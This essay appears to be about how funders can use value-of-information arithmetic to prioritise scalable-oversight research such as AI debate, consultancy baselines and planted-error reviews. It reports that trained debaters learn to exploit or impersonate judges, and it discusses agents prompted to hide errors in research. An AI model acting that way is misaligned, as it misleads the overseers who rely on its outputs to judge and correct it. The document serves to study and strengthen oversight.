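Health economists choose between possible studies using the value of information, which is the expected gain from seeing a result before making a decision. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) distinguishes the value of removing all uncertainty from the expected value of the data that one study would collect, which cannot be higher. *Value of Information* (2017) subtracts the cost of the study, in the same units, to find the net benefit.

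Suppose a funder can support an oversight agenda that is worth 100 units if it is sound and nothing if it isn't, or an alternative that is certain to be worth 30. The funder gives the agenda a 0.4 probability of being sound, so it is worth 40 on average and gets the money. A test can improve on this only if a null result would make the funder switch:

value of the test = probability of a null × (value of the alternative − value of the agenda after a null)

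The test in the worked example of Bayes' rule has a power of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05. If the implementation is 95 per cent likely to be adequate, a null result has a probability of 0.627 and lowers the belief to 0.09. If it is only 50 per cent likely, a null result has a probability of 0.78 and lowers the belief to 0.27.

95% likely to be adequate: 0.627 × (30 − 9.1) ≈ 13.1

50% likely to be adequate: 0.78 × (30 − 26.9) ≈ 2.4

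If a unit is worth $20,000, the funder should pay up to about $262,000 for the stronger test but only $48,000 for the weaker one. These values also depend on the alternative.

| Value of the alternative | Choice without a test | Value of the weaker test | Value of the stronger test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Agenda | 0 | 10.0 | 15 |
| 30 | Agenda | 2.4 | 13.1 | 18 |
| 50 | Alternative | 8.0 | 15.7 | 20 |

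When the alternative is worth 25, the weaker test adds nothing, because the funder would support the agenda even after a null result, when it is still worth 26.9. When the alternative is worth 50, the funder initially prefers it to the agenda, and only a positive result could change that choice. Doubts about the implementation weaken a positive result less than a null one, so a sceptic can have more reason than an enthusiast to pay for a rough test.

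Enlarging the sample does little to improve a badly implemented test. With the alternative at 30, raising the power of the weaker test from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 1.3 units, while raising the chance that it is adequately implemented to 95 per cent adds 10.7. This is a good argument for pilots. The UK AI Security Institute asks applicants to its Alignment Project for small trials that would improve the design of human debate studies.

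### Six conditions

This calculation and the faults in earlier experiments suggest six conditions for a test worth funding:

- at least one possible result would change a decision;
- a null would help to show whether the idea or the implementation failed;
- the baselines include open consultancy;
- the capability gap between model and judge varies;
- the models train in the protocol, if the claim is about training;
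- people act as judges, if the claim is about people.

The funder can check the first condition by writing down what they would do after each possible result. If they would do the same thing every time, the test has no value for that decision. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier company using scalable oversight protocols in production. So for now, most of the decisions a result could change are about research budgets and whether to try a protocol in training.

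Safety cases can help identify useful tests. UK AISI's alignment team sketched a safety case for debate to find gaps in that agenda, and it plans to do the same for other promising agendas. Pfau's *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* describes this as a way to break a large problem into parts that researchers can test. A result that fills such a gap has an obvious use, whereas another gain in average accuracy may not.

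Funders usually need to set aside money to fix a flawed experiment and rerun it before they can tell whether the idea or the test was at fault. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael describes an AI judge that agreed with consultants about 90 per cent of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it might have with a better judge. His group trained a better-calibrated judge and repeated the comparison. Debate was still the only protocol in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy, so the first judge's flaw could not explain the result.

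Elasky and colleagues recommend checking both the critic and the judge for faults before the main experiment. In one of their failed pairings, which used two of OpenAI's open models, the critic was slightly worse than the judge working from the answer alone. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge had checked the solution for itself 67 to 82 per cent of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31 per cent with one. A pilot on a few dozen problems could have revealed both faults.

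Open consultancy should be one of the baselines because people often do worse with an AI system than the system does alone. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. In their own preliminary experiment, GPT-3.5 was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for people who only discussed the questions with it.

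A test with a realistic baseline may still not be adversarial. In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree with the solution is part of a "scaffolded grader", not a debate. The researchers agreed that their version was not adversarial. They wanted to test debaters under pressure to win but warned that this might be expensive. A funder who wants evidence about dishonest models should pay for that test as well as the baseline.

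Whether an oversight method helps can depend on the size of the capability gap. In the Google DeepMind training study, a rebuttal helped only after Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. A team that tested only one of these judges would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

### Why training deserves its own test

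A funder can also use the value-of-information method to choose which question about an agenda to fund. Suppose the 0.4 probability in the example is the product of two independent probabilities, 0.8 that judges can use good criticism and 0.5 that training won't teach the debaters to exploit the judges. If either claim turns out to be false, the agenda is worthless and the funder should switch to the alternative worth 30.

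perfect answer about judges: 0.2 × 30 = 6

perfect answer about training: 0.5 × 30 = 15

In this example, an experiment that studies only how judges use criticism can be worth at most 6 units, however large it is. The figures are invented, but the uncertainty about training is real, since Kenton et al. and Wells et al. got conflicting results.

Experiments that only prompt models are a poor guide to how trained models behave. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution. Both learned the same fault-finding style, because both received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely later. The honest critics in the study by Elasky and colleagues might therefore have changed in the same way if the researchers had rewarded them for winning.

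When Kenton and colleagues instructed the model to give wrong answers, training taught it to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. This is encouraging, but misalignment induced by a prompt is mild. The researchers did not test models that had learned to misbehave, leaving that for later work.

### Rough costs of five candidates

The published studies seldom give a budget, so the estimates below combine a few known prices with assumed hours and pay rates. They leave out overheads.

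| Experiment | Rough cost | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Another prompted debate on a question-answering dataset | $25,000 | Usually none |
| Trained debate with human judges | $18,000 for the judges, plus training | Whether to use debate in training |
| Research tasks that only experts can check | $120,000 | Which protocol to develop for such tasks |
| Completed research from after the model's knowledge cutoff | $47,000 | How much research to give to agents |
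| Planted errors in research papers | $36,000 | Whether to rely on human review of agents' research |

### Another prompted debate

Model use costs very little in this kind of experiment. The research group Arcadia Alignment estimated that 52,500 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about $500, or roughly a cent each. At that price, a solution, a critique and a rebuttal for each of 1,000 questions would cost $30. Long reasoning, which the group had turned off, would raise the cost. The main expense is staff time. A month of a researcher's work at $150 an hour comes to $24,000, although agents could do some of it for less.

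Suitable questions are harder to find than they used to be. The team behind *When does debate help a weak judge* abandoned three datasets because too many of the labels were wrong, and found that its models had already reached the ceiling on four others. Wrong labels also hide part of any gain. If a share e of two-way labels is wrong at random:

measured gain = true gain × (1 − 2e)

If one label in ten is wrong, a true gain of 10 points shows up as 8 points, and the experiment needs roughly one and a half times as many questions to detect it.

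Another study of prompted debate would meet few of the six conditions, and it would probably share its dataset or type of judge with earlier studies. A funder should normally turn it down as a standalone project. It can still be a sensible pilot, for example to check whether the critic is good enough before a team pays for training.

### A cheaper screen before training

Arcadia Alignment spent its $500 a question on a more ambitious experiment than an ordinary prompted debate. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model scored every combination for about $3 a question. The researchers could then imitate the pressure of training by selecting the solutions that scored best, without changing the model.

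On programming problems, selecting solutions for high scores from the judge raised those scores but made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference, which suggests that an ordinary prompted critic might be enough.

That conclusion conflicts with the training study. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the model it criticises. Selection can't reproduce habits that spread from one question to another during training, such as impersonating the judge, which the baseline model eventually did in nearly every answer. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit and describes success on its test as necessary but not sufficient for success in training.

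At about $14,000 for 28 questions, the method is a cheap way to discard protocols that fail even under mild pressure, but it should not be used to decide which parts of a protocol need training. The price rises steeply with the length of the debate. Without the rebuttals, each question would need only about 2,550 calls, or about $25.

### Trained debate with human judges

Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters but used an AI judge, while Carro and colleagues used human judges but only prompted the debaters. An experiment with both trained debaters and human judges would test a claim that matters more to companies, because they still rely on human judgement for much of their model training. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that people are fast becoming the weak link.

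People can't judge every debate during training, as the AI judge in the Google DeepMind study gave eight verdicts on each attempt. A more practical design would train the debaters against an AI judge, save the model at three points during training, and show people debates from each. Other people would see open consultancy from a model trained for the same length of time. If people's accuracy fell as training went on, the debaters would be learning to mislead them.

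An experiment needs about 390 independent judgments per group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent. With six groups, that is 2,340 judgments, which would cost about $18,000 at 15 minutes each and $30 an hour. The experiment would need more judgments if some came from the same person or concerned the same question.

The training would probably cost more than the judges, but Kenton and colleagues give no price. They say that debate needs more training steps than the baseline, and that using separate models for the two roles would double the memory required. Long debates would also make judging more expensive. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a design in which the judge evaluates the whole transcript, which makes some questions extremely expensive to settle.

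One weakness of this design is that the debaters learn to persuade a model, not a person. A good result would justify a second stage, in which the team trains the debaters using a reward model trained on people's verdicts. The design is still the strongest candidate for a company that can already train suitable models. A university that can't train them would do better to provide the judges for someone else's debates.

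### The AI Security Institute's proposals

In their May 2026 paper on automated alignment research, Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on research tasks that have no clear success criteria. Such tasks with known answers are hard to find, but the team suggests two sources.

One experiment worth paying for now would apply sandwiching to research judgement, using work that experts can check and other people can't. Tasks in which several pieces of evidence share a weakness would be especially useful, since current protocols handle these badly. For example, non-experts might read ten medical studies, four of them based on the same patients, and estimate the probability that a drug works. Researchers could then compare how well debate, guided review and open consultancy help them do this.

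Experts are the main expense. If three of them spend four hours on each of 50 tasks at $150 an hour, their work costs $90,000, and 1,000 hours of non-experts' time at $30 an hour adds $30,000. The team should first pay the experts for a few tasks and measure how often they agree. If they disagree on most of those tasks, paying for the rest would produce an unreliable answer key.

The other source is research that finished after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. The team gives people and agents the notes and code from the middle of a project and asks them to continue it or predict what the project found. The correct answer then comes from an experiment rather than a panel's opinion. Using older models with earlier cutoffs would make more projects suitable and also vary the capability gap.

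Suppose a researcher spends five hours preparing each of 30 projects, and two non-experts then spend eight hours each on every project, one with an agent's help and one without. At $150 an hour for the researcher and $50 for each non-expert, the total is about $47,000. The agents must not have web access, or they could look up the answer. Published findings can also be wrong, and projects that reached publication may be easier to predict than those that failed, so the sample should include unpublished projects where possible.

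Bowkis and colleagues also suggest an experiment in which one team prompts an agent to hide mistakes in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with an agent's help. The researchers then record which kinds of error go undetected and how serious they are. If two reviewers each spent six hours on every paper, reviewing 20 papers would cost $36,000 at $150 an hour. If the papers contained 100 planted errors and the reviewers caught 80, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate would be roughly 72 to 88 per cent.

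A team that plants errors has an answer key, because it knows where they are. But errors that an agent makes by accident may look different from planted ones, as may have happened in OpenAI's work on code critics. The team can partly check this by having two people review unaltered papers separately. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, they have found 25 between them. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30, suggesting they missed five. This estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see.

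Of the institute's three proposals, the planted-error experiment should probably be funded first. Companies already have agents that produce more research than people can read, and even a poor result would help these companies by showing which errors their reviews miss. The experiment can also compare several review methods on the same papers, including a single agent's opinion.

### How much to spend on unlikely agendas

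A funder also has to divide money between agendas. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate parts of a list of 105 technical research directions, because uncertainty about which directions reduce risk most per extra dollar was holding back progress. With so few experts rating so many directions, a funder's starting probabilities will be rough.

Suppose one agenda has a 0.4 chance of being sound and another a 0.1 chance, and both would be equally valuable. The best division depends on how quickly extra money loses its effect:

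- If every dollar does as much good as the last, the stronger agenda should get everything.
- If four times the money does twice as much good, the weaker agenda should get about 6 per cent.
- If each doubling of the money adds the same amount, the weaker agenda should get 20 per cent.

Nobody has measured these returns for oversight research, but 6 to 20 per cent of the budget is a reasonable starting range for an agenda with a quarter of the stronger agenda's chance of success. The weaker agenda should get more if it would fail for different reasons. If the two have chances of 0.4 and 0.1 and are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 0.46. If the weaker one can succeed only when the stronger one does, that chance stays at 0.4. Two versions of debate that need people to follow a long argument may well fail together, whereas weak-to-strong training doesn't depend on anyone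 following the argument.

A funder can learn more from a strong test of an unlikely agenda than from a weak test of a likelier one, so money for unlikely agendas should go mainly to strong tests. In the earlier example, with an alternative worth 30, the stronger test of an agenda with a 0.1 chance of success is worth about 4.7 units, while the weaker test of the agenda with a 0.4 chance is worth 2.4.

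The argument for concentrating funding is that small grants often pay for bad tests. In this example, five teams that each have a 50 per cent chance of implementing their test adequately would together produce 12 units, even if the values of their tests added up. One team with a 95 per cent chance would produce 13.1. A team with money for only one run might also miss a fix as simple as the word limit in debate training.

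Both arguments can be right if they apply to different amounts of money. A large funder could pay for one or two trained experiments at full scale and keep perhaps a tenth of its budget for careful tests of less likely agendas. A small funder has less need to spread its money, because what matters is how the whole field divides its spending. If companies already pay for debate and nobody supports a promising alternative, a small foundation could reasonably give everything to the alternative, even if it thinks debate is more likely to work.
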